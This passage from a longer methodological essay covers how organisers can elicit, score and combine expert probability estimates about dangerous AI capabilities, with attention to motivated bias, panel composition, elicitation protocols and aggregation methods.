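| 2 | 33% | 84% |
| 3 | 37% | 112% |

A probability of 123 per cent is impossible, but a panel's inflated total may look reasonable. If five independent routes each deserve a probability of 8 per cent, the chance that at least one works is 34 per cent. If the expert instead gives each route 15 per cent, because it seems more likely while they are thinking about it, the total rises to 56 per cent.

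Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain such results by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, so an event seems more probable when its description names more of its parts. This may have happened to some extent in the survey of AI researchers. When asked about advances in AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, 47 per cent of respondents gave this outcome more than a 10 per cent chance. When the question named human inability to control AI as the cause, 51 per cent did, although that is only one way the outcome could happen. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

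The number of options also matters. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities are biased towards an equal split among the options they see. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related work, supported the effect but found that it depended more on context than expected. Suppose an expert's own view gives unlisted routes 40 per cent, but her answer is 70 per cent her own view and 30 per cent an equal split. If the form has three options, including one for unlisted routes, she will write 38 per cent for that option. If it has eight, she will write 32. An organiser who hopes X is impossible could unknowingly lower this figure by listing the known routes in more detail.

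Witteman and colleagues recommend making experts estimate all the options together and forcing the total to 100. This does not work directly for routes, because two can both succeed, but it does work if the question is which will succeed first. In the independent version of the example, there is a 6 per cent chance that both routes work. If each is then equally likely to come first, the answers are 12 per cent for the known route, 37 for an unlisted one and 51 for neither by the end of 2030. Witteman and colleagues also advise against vague options like "other", but the organiser has to accept one here, because nobody can precisely describe a route that nobody has thought of.

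A plain yes-or-no question about the result is a useful check. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 doctors in Tel Aviv about a patient with a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the chance of one of four possible outcomes, and the four averages added up to 164 per cent. When they asked medical students about only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99 per cent. So the organiser should ask for the overall chance of X first and about the routes afterwards. If an expert says 30 per cent overall but her estimates for the routes imply 49, she may have forgotten the unlisted routes when answering the first question or inflated them when answering the second, and she is the best person to work out which.

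### A vague question and a precise one

One expert might take the question "Will AI soon be able to help people make biological weapons?" to mean helping a complete novice who works alone, within a year or two, and answer 5 per cent. Another might take it to mean giving any useful help to a trained biologist, and answer 95 per cent. They may agree about every fact, and nobody will ever be able to show that either was wrong. An expert who badly wants the answer to be no can also settle on the more demanding reading without effort.

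A more precise version could be: "By 31 December 2028, will a randomised trial of at least 300 people without laboratory training find that those using the best available AI system, with its safeguards removed, complete a set of harmless laboratory tasks at least twice as often as those using only the internet?" The question would name a public institute to judge the published results and would be void if nobody ran such a trial.

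With this wording, experts answer the same question and their answers can be scored. But the result could depend on luck. If about 7 per cent of the internet group succeeded, as in the Active Site trial, a "yes" would need roughly 20 successes in the AI group against 10 in the internet group, and chance could easily move either number by three or four. The threshold is also arbitrary, since an AI system that raised success by 90 per cent would count as a "no".

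The precise question can also miss the danger that prompted it. The most worrying people may have some training. Raising their success rate from 30 to 55 per cent with AI could matter far more than any effect on novices, but a trial of novices would not detect it. A precise question can also suggest a danger that a laboratory trial does not detect. AI outscored virologists on a written test but did not measurably help the Active Site novices in the laboratory.

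So the organiser needs the loose question as well, tidied up as far as possible, and needs to know how the two are connected. She can ask each expert how likely the danger is if the precise question resolves as "yes", and how likely if it resolves as "no". Suppose the answers are 50 and 15 per cent, and the expert gives "yes" a 30 per cent chance. Her overall estimate of the danger should be

0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.15 = 0.26.

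The trial would move her estimate to 50 or 15 per cent, so it is worth asking about. If she had answered 28 and 25 instead, she would learn almost nothing about the danger from the trial, even if it settled the question, and the organiser should look for a better one. These conditional answers are forecasts of the expert's own future opinion, and the virology test gave some reason to doubt that experts will follow them, so the organiser should put the loose question to the panel again once the result is in.

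## How to choose the experts and take their estimates

Once the organiser has settled the question, she has to find people to answer it, and most of those she invites will say no. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how much AI could help attackers, and nine took part, about one in five. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, sent 826 direct invitations and got 163 completed surveys, a similar rate.

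People who care strongly about a subject are more likely to give up their time for it, so refusals can bias a panel even when nobody intends it. Suppose 60 people are qualified, 20 of whom dread the capability. If 36 per cent of those 20 accept and 12 per cent of the others do, the panel will have about twelve members, seven of whom dread it, so a third of the field will make up more than half of the panel. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers. About 109 of their 272 participants came through a public sign-up form or professional networks.

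### Whom to invite

The organiser can limit this by sorting candidates by what they probably want before she invites them, and filling a set number of places from each group. The mix changes the average estimate. Suppose the true probability is 0.60 and each member's estimate shifts by 0.4 in log odds toward the outcome they want, which is roughly the largest shift in the laboratory experiments on fear. If all ten members dread the capability, their average estimate will be 0.50. With eight who dread it and two who want it, the average will be 0.54, and with five of each it will be 0.60. This assumes that both sides are equally biased, which nobody can count on.

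For some capabilities, the organiser can't balance the panel with experts who hope for opposite answers. No decent person hopes that AI will help someone make a biological weapon, for example. But experts still differ in what they would gain or lose from the answer. If all the available experts would prefer the same answer, the organiser should say so when she reports the estimate.

The panel also needs a mix of expertise. For biological risks, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recommends biosecurity experts who can judge what test scores mean in the real world, weapons experts who can tell whether a threat is realistic, and people who work in biodefence.

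At least one member should be good at finding mistakes. Morrison wanted Serber at the 1946 conference for this reason, and Fermi asked for a pessimist as able as Teller. A critic is useful for the errors she finds, whatever her own estimate, so the organiser should check her record of finding them. Someone who has shown that one AI test overstated the models' abilities and that another understated them is a better choice than someone who always finds errors in the same direction.

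Advocates of a project usually know more about it than anyone else, and a panel that excludes them will miss things. They should present their case and answer questions, but they should not write the summary. Serber believed that Teller wrote the conclusion of the 1946 report and dropped the changes they had agreed on. Opponents should not write the summary either, since the six members who wrote the GAC's majority annex made the odds sound worse than the main report did. Someone who gave no estimate should write it, and every expert should see it before release and be allowed to attach a dissent.

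### Recording what each expert hopes for

When an expert accepts, the organiser should ask her to write down a few things:

- which answer she hopes for, on a scale from −3 (strongly hopes it is impossible) to +3 (strongly hopes it is possible)
- what she or her employer would gain or lose from each answer, including shares, grants, contracts and reputation
- what she has already said about it in public
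- how recently she has worked with the best current AI models.

Before making any estimate, an expert should record on a form what she hopes the answer will be. Once she has decided that the capability is unlikely, she may remember having hoped for that all along, or play down the hope so that her estimate looks impartial. The form should take five minutes to fill in and contain no arguments. Discussion of whether anyone should develop the capability can wait until she has given her estimates.

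These records allow comparisons between people who wanted different answers, which historians of the Super have had to make from diaries and letters. They also let the organiser spot a lopsided panel in time to invite more people. But an expert who wants to mislead the panel can also misstate her hopes, and honest people often have mixed feelings about which answer they want.

Disclosing an adviser's interests can make the advice worse. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported an experiment in which people briefly saw a jar of coins and guessed the coins' value with help from advisers who could examine the jar closely. Advisers who earned more when the guesses were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when the guesses were high suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose this interest. The guessers discounted the disclosed advice,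 but not by enough, and their average guess rose from about $17 without disclosure to about $18 with it.

Perhaps the advisers felt that disclosure gave them permission to exaggerate, or perhaps they expected people to discount their advice and exaggerated to compensate. Either could happen on an expert panel, so it is safer to let people with large financial stakes supply evidence but not estimates. The organiser should publish the remaining experts' financial interests, because the public has a right to know. She can keep the experts' answers about their hopes confidential and link them to the estimates by a code.

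Saeri and colleagues note that some of their panellists may work for organisations with an interest in AI policy, but argue that anonymous, pooled answers limit the effect of any one person's interests. That is true, but if most of the panel shares an interest, pooling leaves its effect in the average.

### Five kinds of motivational bias

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) lists five ways wishes can distort a judgement. The examples in the table are invented.

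| Bias | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affect | A strong feeling about an outcome colours the estimate | An expert who is horrified by engineered viruses misjudges how hard they are to make |
| Confirmation | People collect and use evidence that supports what they believe | A sceptic studies only the tests that AI failed |
| Desirability of an outcome | A welcome outcome seems more likely | An expert who hopes AI will fail at a task thinks failure more likely than it is |
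| Caution about harm | People lean towards the worse outcome to be prudent | An evaluator raises the odds of an attack to be on the safe side |
| Desirability of a decision | People adjust estimates to favour a choice they prefer | An opponent of new rules gives a low probability so that the rules look unnecessary |

These categories don't separate wishful thinking from strategic misreporting, because Montibeller and von Winterfeldt include both conscious and unconscious distortion. The opponent of new rules may be lying, or may have convinced himself that the low figure is right. They found only anecdotal evidence for the last bias in the table.

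They consider all five biases hard to correct. Mistakes of logic are often easier, since an expert who has given two events together a higher probability than one of them alone will usually see the error when someone points it out. There is no similar way to show an expert that hope has skewed an estimate. The only remedy they suggest for all five is to use several experts with different points of view.

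They also recommend hypothetical bets. Suppose an expert says there is a 35 per cent chance of a capability by 2030. The analyst asks whether she would rather win an imaginary prize if the capability arrives by then or if she draws a red ball from an urn with 35 red balls in 100. If she prefers the urn, she probably believes the chance is below 35 per cent, and the analyst can change the number of red balls until she has no preference. This can expose a figure she stated without quite believing it, but it won't correct one she sincerely believes. Some people would also prefer the urn only because they dislike profiting from a disaster.

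### Five procedures for taking estimates

Organisers don't have to invent a procedure. The table compares five established ones.

| Procedure | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SRI interview | An analyst interviews one expert: explains the purpose and looks for motives, defines the quantity, brings out the evidence, takes the probabilities, then checks them | One expert's probabilities |
| Delphi | Experts answer privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and answer again, usually two or three times | The spread or average of the last answers |
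| SHELF | Experts make private judgements, discuss them with a facilitator, then agree on a group judgement | One agreed set of probabilities |
| IDEA | Experts investigate and answer privately, discuss the answers, then answer privately again | An average of the second answers |
| SSHAC | Specialists supply data, advocates argue for their models, evaluators weigh all of them and build the estimate, and a review panel watches throughout | A range that covers the defensible views |

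*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël Von Holstein, 1975) describes the interview method of the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), and *Probability Encoding Manual* (Matheson and Stael von Holstein, 1978) is a handbook for it, written for an American defence research agency. This method addresses motives most directly, because the analyst begins by asking what the expert stands to gain or lose from the answer. A good analyst can also notice hesitation that a questionnaire would miss. But the expert never has to face a colleague who disagrees, and the analyst may also hope for a particular answer.

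Delphi relies on anonymity. A junior researcher can contradict a famous one without either knowing who the other is, and nobody loses face by changing an answer. But nobody can cross-examine an anonymous comment. A participant who reads that "the remaining obstacles are minor" can't tell whether the comment comes from the person who built the system or from someone who has only read about it.

*SHELF* (Gosling, 2018) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, in which a facilitator leads a group of experts to a consensus. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes the aim of that consensus as the view of a "rational impartial observer". The experts agree on what such an observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so each can set aside a personal preference without renouncing it. SHELF's standard record also has a place for declarations of interest.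 However, requiring agreement gives power to the most stubborn member. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt warn that the views of groups seeking consensus can become more extreme than those their members started with, and that this can magnify wishful thinking.

The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") has experts discuss a question without requiring them to agree. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, was written for conservation and natural resource management, where experts often have to judge things nobody has measured. Each expert gives a second answer privately after the discussion, so a loud advocate can influence colleagues only by persuading them.

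SSHAC takes its name from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which designed it for estimating earthquake risk at nuclear sites. *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (Ake, Munson and colleagues, 2018) gives each participant a defined role. A *proponent* argues for a particular model, while an *evaluator* must weigh all the models impartially, including any that she invented. Under these roles, Teller would have been a proponent of the classical Super in 1946, and somebody else would have written the conclusion. The drawback is that a full study can take years, and AI systems change much faster than earthquake faults.

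IDEA, with SSHAC's separation of advocates from evaluators added, is probably the best starting point for most panels on AI. It takes only a few weeks and never requires people with opposite hopes to agree on a single estimate.

Another procedure, from a study of accidents at nuclear power plants, is worth borrowing from because it had experts do their own research between meetings. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, the experts first met to exchange concerns, then carried out separate studies. This gave them time to gather better information, as Ulam did for the classical Super. When they met again, they discussed their methods before anyone revealed a probability. Interviewers then took each expert's estimates individually, the group discussed the differences, and the organisers averaged the results without asking for agreement.

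### Two recent panels on AI

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method. In September 2025, their experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause different levels of harm over five years. In October and November, they saw the group's answers and anonymous reasons, and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds. On average, they gave a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because a catastrophe could mean either more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

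The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, which makes sense because someone who studies discrimination may know little about cyberattacks. But as Saeri and colleagues point out, this also means that the people who rated dangerous capabilities were mostly people who had chosen to work on them, perhaps out of worry. They also found that the rounds exposed disagreements about the most extreme outcomes without settling them.

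Murray and colleagues used IDEA with nine experts to study one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For each quantity, the experts gave a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within that range. Letting experts set their own range is meant to reduce overconfidence. Professional forecasters then led an online discussion, and the experts answered again in private.

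Each expert had to give 50 sets of estimates per round, one for each of the attack's ten components at each of five levels of AI capability. Murray and colleagues saved some effort by leaving out any step that already succeeded at least 85 per cent of the time without AI. An organiser who wants experts to look hard for flaws in their own reasoning should probably ask far fewer questions.

Murray and colleagues produced thousands more estimates by asking a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. Its probabilities were close to the human ones, but it often predicted much smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers, and its estimates showed less uncertainty. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated ratings agreed only moderately with human ones and showed a positive bias.

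A simulated expert can be biased even though it has no shares to protect or career to advance. It learned from text by people with hopes of their own, and the company that trained it has an interest in the answer. Five characters played by one model are also much less independent than five people. Simulated experts may help find arguments that the panel has missed, but they are a poor replacement for a human critic.

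### Tests of particular safeguards

*Private first estimates.* There is a strong case for having experts answer alone first. In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues reported an experiment in which 144 students answered factual questions several times. When the students could see one another's answers, their answers grew more alike and they became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people produce better and more varied ideas alone than when they brainstorm together. Private answers also give the organiser a record of what each person thought before anyone applied pressure.

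*Considering the opposite.* In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder. Asking readers to be fair and unbiased did not help, but they became much fairer when told to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. This experiment is especially relevant here because it is one of the few tests in which people cared about the answer. An expert who has just dismissed a successful AI demonstration could ask whether she would have found the same faults in a failed one.

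*Forecasting training.* Welton Chang, Eva Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that, over four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments, less than an hour of training in probability and common errors improved people's Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. An average score of 0.25 would fall to between 0.22 and 0.24. The gain is worth an hour, but most of those forecasters had no strong wishes about the events, so the training may help less when people do. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considers calibration training especially important for biological risks, because experts can't check their judgements against a long record of past attacks as they can in cybersecurity.

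*Accountability.* Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock's 1999 research review concluded that people think more self-critically when they learn beforehand that they must justify their judgements to a well-informed audience that wants accuracy and whose opinion they don't know. If they know the audience's opinion, they tend to move towards it. So the organiser should tell experts in advance that they will have to explain their reasoning, and should not let them find out what the minister hopes to hear.

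*Devil's advocates.* In a 2001 study, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers found that real dissenters stimulated better thinking than people assigned to argue the other side, in any of three versions of the devil's advocate role. People may discount an objection if they know that the speaker is only playing a part. An organiser should invite a real dissenter like Serber if one can be found, and appoint a devil's advocate only if everybody on the panel already agrees.

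In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find evidence that would settle the matter. Saeri and colleagues suggest trying this where Delphi fails to resolve a disagreement. Results so far are modest, since the concerned and sceptical forecasters whom Rosenberg and colleagues brought together hardly changed their views. It is still a good way to find out what people disagree about, which matters because each side may otherwise assume that the other is fooling itself.

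### From invitation to final number

An organiser with about six weeks could combine these methods as follows:

1. Invite experts from groups with different interests, and collect their statements of what they hope for.
2. Send everyone the same question and the same evidence, including material chosen by advocates and by critics.
3. Give an hour of training, with practice questions. Some can be seed questions, which later help to measure each expert's accuracy.
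4. Let the experts work alone for two or three weeks, then take a private estimate from each, with reasons and the best argument that the estimate is wrong.
5. Check each estimate with hypothetical bets, and ask about any contradictions.
6. Circulate the estimates and reasons without names.
7. Hold a meeting at which advocates present their case, critics question it, and nobody has to agree.
8. Take a second private estimate, and ask each expert what changed her mind.

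The second estimate is the expert's final number, but the organiser should keep the first one too. If an expert moves from 30 to 45 per cent and cites a test result she had not seen before, the meeting has worked. If she can give no reason for the change, she may have gone along with the others.

When the question concerns a date, the experts in step 4 should give the probability that the event will happen by each of several set years. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt report that people are less overconfident when they give probabilities for fixed values than when they give a value for a fixed probability, such as the year by which they are 75 per cent sure the event will have happened.

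### Why scoring fails when the expert cares about the decision

An expert who cares only about her Brier score does best by stating what she believes. Now suppose that a high estimate will lead the government to do something she opposes. Let *p* be the probability she believes and *r* the one she reports. Every increase in *r* makes the unwelcome decision more likely, at a cost to her of *c* per unit of reported probability. She wants to minimise her expected Brier score plus this cost:

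*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² + *cr* = (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*) + *cr*.

The middle term does not depend on what she reports. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives

2(*r* − *p*) + *c* = 0, so *r* = *p* − *c*/2.

If she believes the probability is 0.55 and *c* is 0.2, her best report is 0.45. The government hears that the capability is less likely than not, although she thinks the opposite. An expert who wants the decision has a negative *c*. With the same belief and a *c* of −0.2, that expert would report 0.65.

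Small misreports are penalized only slightly because the penalty grows with the square of the error. Moving from 0.55 to 0.45 raises her expected Brier score by only 0.01, while giving her a benefit of 0.02 in what she cares about. Larger rewards for accuracy reduce the distortion only in proportion, so making the score count ten times as much would cut it from ten percentage points to one. No plausible reward would outweigh the feelings of a physicist who thinks her answer could lead to the destruction of cities.

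*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) analyses a decision that changes abruptly at a threshold. A mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if the chance of rain is high enough. The weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, only has to push the estimate over the threshold to get the ceremony moved. Similarly, if a government will act at a probability of 0.50, an expert who believes 0.55 can prevent action by reporting slightly less than 0.50, which worsens her expected score by only about 0.0025.

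### Remedies and their limits

**Anonymity** removes the part of *c* that comes from an expert's fear of punishment or hope of reward by an employer or minister. It does not affect the part that comes from caring about the result, and it may make lying easier because nobody will hold her accountable for her estimate.

**A larger panel** weakens the incentive. If the government averages ten estimates and scores each expert separately, each expert's report has a tenth of the influence it would have alone. Her *c* falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and she reports 0.54 instead of 0.45. Even if all ten have the same motive, the average will be off by only one percentage point. This stops working if they coordinate, or if they care so much that even a tenth of the influence is worth lying for.

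**Separating the estimators from the decision** means that one group estimates the probabilities and another recommends what to do. The GAC did both. Separation removes the estimators' temptation to make the odds fit their own recommendation, but they will usually know what the decision is about and can guess which number would stop it.

**Hiding the threshold** makes that guess harder. Boutilier finds that hiding it can reduce the incentive to misreport but not remove it. The table shows the best report for an expert who would lose 0.2 if the government went ahead. In the last column, the expert thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

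| Her belief | Her report if she knows the threshold is 0.50 | Her report if she does not know the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Just under 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.70 | Just under 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 |

Keeping the threshold secret halves the distortion for an expert whose belief is 0.70. But it also leads an expert whose belief is 0.95 to understate it. She was honest when she knew the threshold, because she would have lost too much by reporting a number below it.

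**Compensation** is Boutilier's own solution. The government works out how much the expert would gain or lose from its decision and pays her an amount that cancels this out. In the example above, it would pay her 0.2 for each unit of probability she reports, and she would do best by reporting 0.55. But the government has to know what she wants. If it pays 0.15 per unit when she stands to lose 0.2, she will report 0.525. If she secretly favours the decision as strongly as the government thinks she opposes it, the payment adds to her bias, and she will report 0.75.

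Boutilier therefore advises choosing experts who have little stake in the decision, who share the decision maker's interests, or who can be required to answer. The government in 1949 could not have replaced Fermi the way a town can replace a weather forecaster, and it is hard to imagine a payment that would have offset his feelings about the Super.

**Conditional questions** address the problem that an estimate can change the probability it describes, for example by attracting money to a project. Suppose the chance of success is 0.5 plus a fifth of whatever probability the expert announces. Only an announcement of 62.5 per cent would be accurate. But she gets her best expected Brier score by announcing 66.7 per cent, because a higher announcement makes success likelier, and likelier events are easier to score well on. The true chance is then 63.3 per cent. So she has a reason to exaggerate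 even if she doesn't care whether the project succeeds. In the simulations in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), such errors were often greater than 5 to 10 per cent.

Asking for the chance of success given a stated level of effort avoids this, because the question then assumes the same effort whatever the expert answers. But Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that nobody can score a forecast about a course of action that nobody takes. An expert who opposes a weapon could say that an all-out effort has a 5 per cent chance of success. If the government believes her, it won't make the effort, and her forecast will never be tested.

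*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows that making such forecasts strictly honest requires the decision maker to choose at random, giving every available action some chance of being chosen. A company can do this when choosing between two advertisements. For the Super, the United States would have had to hold a lottery that might have led it to start an all-out programme against all advice, or to abandon one it had decided to pursue.

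**Decision scoring rules** avoid the lottery by rewarding the expert for good advice. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, describes a firm that gives or sells its adviser shares in the result, so that the adviser profits when the firm does. The paper proves that such a scheme can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of how valuable it will be, but not an honest probability for a particular outcome. Rewarding the probability as well would tempt the adviser to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. With an ordinary Brier reward, a course of action certain to end badly would earn the adviser a perfect 1, while a better one with four equally likely outcomes would earn only 0.25. These rules therefore can't guarantee a government an honest estimate of the chance of a dangerous capability. The government and the expert would also have to agree on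 what counts as a good result, which was the main dispute in 1949.

All these remedies try to make an expert say what she believes. If hope has already lowered her belief from 0.55 to 0.45, she will report 0.45 even with a perfect incentive scheme, no employer watching, and no influence over the decision.

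## How to combine the estimates, check them for bias and act on them

Even a good procedure leaves some sincere bias in the estimates, but an organiser can look for it if she has recorded what her experts hope for. Suppose eight experts have privately estimated the chance that some AI system will reach a particular dangerous capability by the end of 2030. The four who wrote on their forms that they dread it gave estimates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. The other four, who don't dread it, gave 0.30, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.60.

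### Combining eight estimates

The fourth and fifth of the eight estimates, in order of size, are both 0.30, so the median is 0.30. The organiser can also average the log odds. She converts each probability to log odds (0.10 becomes −2.20 and 0.60 becomes 0.41), averages all eight to get −0.85, and converts that back to a probability of 0.30.

| | Four who dread it | Four who don't | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
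| Median | 0.175 | 0.475 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary average | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Average in log odds | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.30 |

The methods nearly agree here, but an extreme answer affects them very differently. If the most sceptical expert says 0.001 instead of 0.10, the median stays at 0.30 and the ordinary average drops only to 0.31, while the log-odds average falls to 0.19. Someone who wanted to mislead the panel could exploit this sensitivity to extreme answers.

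The log-odds average handles new evidence better than the ordinary average. Suppose a test result is three times as likely if the capability is achievable as if it isn't. With the log-odds average, the organiser gets 0.56 whether she updates the combined figure or lets each expert update and then combines the answers. With the ordinary average, she gets 0.59 if she updates the combined figure and 0.55 if the experts update first.

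She should avoid taking a geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives the example of two experts who say 0.01 and 0.99. The geometric mean is about 0.10, even though both estimates are equally far from 0.5.

It makes sense to publish the median, because one person can hardly move it, and to compare the groups in log odds, because the earlier estimates of laboratory bias used that scale.

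### What the gap between the groups means

The group averages of 0.18 and 0.46 are 1.38 apart in log odds. There are 70 ways to divide these eight estimates into two groups of four, and only four produce a gap this large. If the experts' wishes had nothing to do with their estimates, a gap this large would appear about 6 per cent of the time. That is a reason to suspect bias, but there are other explanations.

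Experts' beliefs may shape their wishes, as Bethe's change of mind about the Super suggests. An AI expert who becomes convinced that a capability is coming may start planning for it and dread it less, while a colleague who thinks it remote has had no reason to adjust. Those who still dread the capability would then give lower estimates even without wishful thinking.

The groups may also know different things. Perhaps the four who dread the capability are mostly biologists, who know how often laboratory work fails, and the others are mostly engineers who have used the newest models. Each group could be reasoning well from only part of the evidence.

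The size of the gap also suggests that dread alone doesn't explain it. The largest shift in the laboratory experiments on fear was about 0.4, less than a third of 1.38. If there is bias, the gap doesn't show which group has it. The four who don't dread the capability may be looking forward to it, and enthusiasm seems to have distorted estimates of the Super more than dread did.

The organiser shouldn't quietly correct anyone's numbers, but she can show how much a correction would change the combined figure. Adding 0.4 to the log odds of the four lower estimates would raise it from 0.30 to 0.34, and adding 1 would raise it to 0.41.

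### Exchanging evidence and asking again

Next, the organiser should find out what each group knows that the other doesn't. She can ask all eight experts about the facts behind their estimates, such as how often a novice with AI help would complete a particular laboratory step. She then sends everyone the best evidence from both groups, with names removed, and asks each expert for a second private estimate.

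Suppose the four who dread the capability now say 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and the others say 0.30, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50. The group averages are 0.27 and 0.41, and the gap between them in log odds has shrunk from 1.38 to 0.62. If the experts can name the evidence that moved them, more than half of the original gap probably came from differences in knowledge.

The estimates might instead stay the same, even though everyone now agrees about the facts. Bias would then be a more likely explanation, although people can honestly weigh the same facts differently. In the rest of the example, nobody changes their estimate. The organiser should report 0.30 for the whole panel, 0.18 for the members who dread the capability and 0.46 for those who don't. An official who saw only the 0.30 would not know that the panel had split according to its members' wishes.

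### Weighting experts by their record

The organiser could also give more weight to experts with better records. The best-known method is the Classical Model, developed by Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology. It uses *seed questions*, whose answers the organiser knows or soon will, and it works as follows:

1. For each seed question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. She should expect the truth to fall below the low value 5 per cent of the time, between the low and middle values 45 per cent, between the middle and high values 45 per cent, and above the high value 5 per cent.
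2. The organiser counts how often the truth fell in each range and calculates how likely a perfectly calibrated expert would be to do at least this badly by chance. This is the expert's accuracy score.
3. The organiser also scores how narrow the expert's ranges are, since someone who gives enormous ranges is seldom wrong but says little.
4. Multiplying the two scores gives the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight at all.

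The accuracy score drops steeply as misses increase. With 20 seed questions, a calibrated expert should miss about twice, once on each side of her range. An expert who misses exactly that often, with the other answers evenly split, scores 1. An expert with two misses on each side scores 0.62, and one with four on each side scores 0.006. Even if the last expert scored twice as high for narrowness as the first, the first would get about 99 per cent of their combined weight.

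Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015 were statistically accurate. This finding strengthens the case for checking experts' records, but it does not show that weighting improves a panel's answer. Several researchers have tested whether it does by comparing performance weights with equal weights. Clemen, an early critic, left out one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2020), Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi set the weights using 80 per cent of the seed questions and tested them on the others, as Colson and Cooke had done.

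| Studies | How researchers tested the weights | Studies in which performance weights did better |
|---|---|---|
| 45 early studies | On the questions used to set them | 44 |
| 14 early studies (Clemen) | On questions left out one at a time | 9 |
| 33 later studies (Colson and Cooke) | On the remaining fifth of the questions | 26 |
| 49 later studies, including those 33 (Cooke and colleagues) | On the remaining fifth of the questions | 42 |

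The 44 out of 45 result is the least informative because, as *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out, the test used the same questions and scoring formula that had set the weights. Clemen's 9 out of 14 could easily be chance. The 42 out of 49 is much stronger evidence, but the advantage came from narrower ranges. The average accuracy score was lower with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

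In a study by Cooke and colleagues, most of the improvement in accuracy came from asking experts for ranges, and weighting the experts by performance added less. Averaging the experts' middle values produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as using the best performance weights.

Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can separate good experts from lucky ones. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who thought ten questions were too few and calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

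Related questions make this worse. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) showed that when one cause affects many answers, a single surprise can make a calibrated expert look badly wrong. In simulations, a test that should have rejected 5 per cent of calibrated experts rejected up to 68 per cent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

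Questions about AI are especially likely to have this problem. If the organiser asks experts to predict the next model's scores on ten tests and the model turns out unusually strong, all ten scores will probably be higher than expected. An expert who underestimated that one model would seem to have made ten mistakes.

The most serious weakness of seed questions here is that they may not arouse any feelings. An expert who dreads a biological attack may not care about next year's chip sales, so she could answer twenty questions about chips perfectly and still be biased about the attack. Suppose the expert who said 0.10 does best on such questions and gets half the weight, while the other seven share the rest equally. The weighted average falls from 0.33 to 0.23. If dread lowered her estimate, the weighting has made the panel's estimate more biased.

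The seed questions should include some with alarming answers and some with comforting ones, for example questions about unpublished results from tests of dangerous capabilities. If an expert is accurate on neutral questions but repeatedly estimates too low when the answer is alarming, this suggests wishful thinking. An organiser will rarely find enough of these questions to calculate reliable weights, so with a panel of eight she should generally weight the experts equally and report whether performance weights would change the result.

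### Publishing dissent

The published estimate should include the highest and lowest answers with the reasons for them. A useful dissent includes a probability, the point of disagreement and the evidence that would change the expert's mind. The expert who answered 0.10 might write, "AI can't teach the practical skills this requires. I would go to 0.40 if a large trial showed that novices had learned them from a model." An official could then ask whether anyone is planning such a trial, which they couldn't do if the report said only that "one member was more sceptical".

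Views on whether anyone should develop the capability belong in a separate statement, and each dissenter should approve the final wording of their dissent.

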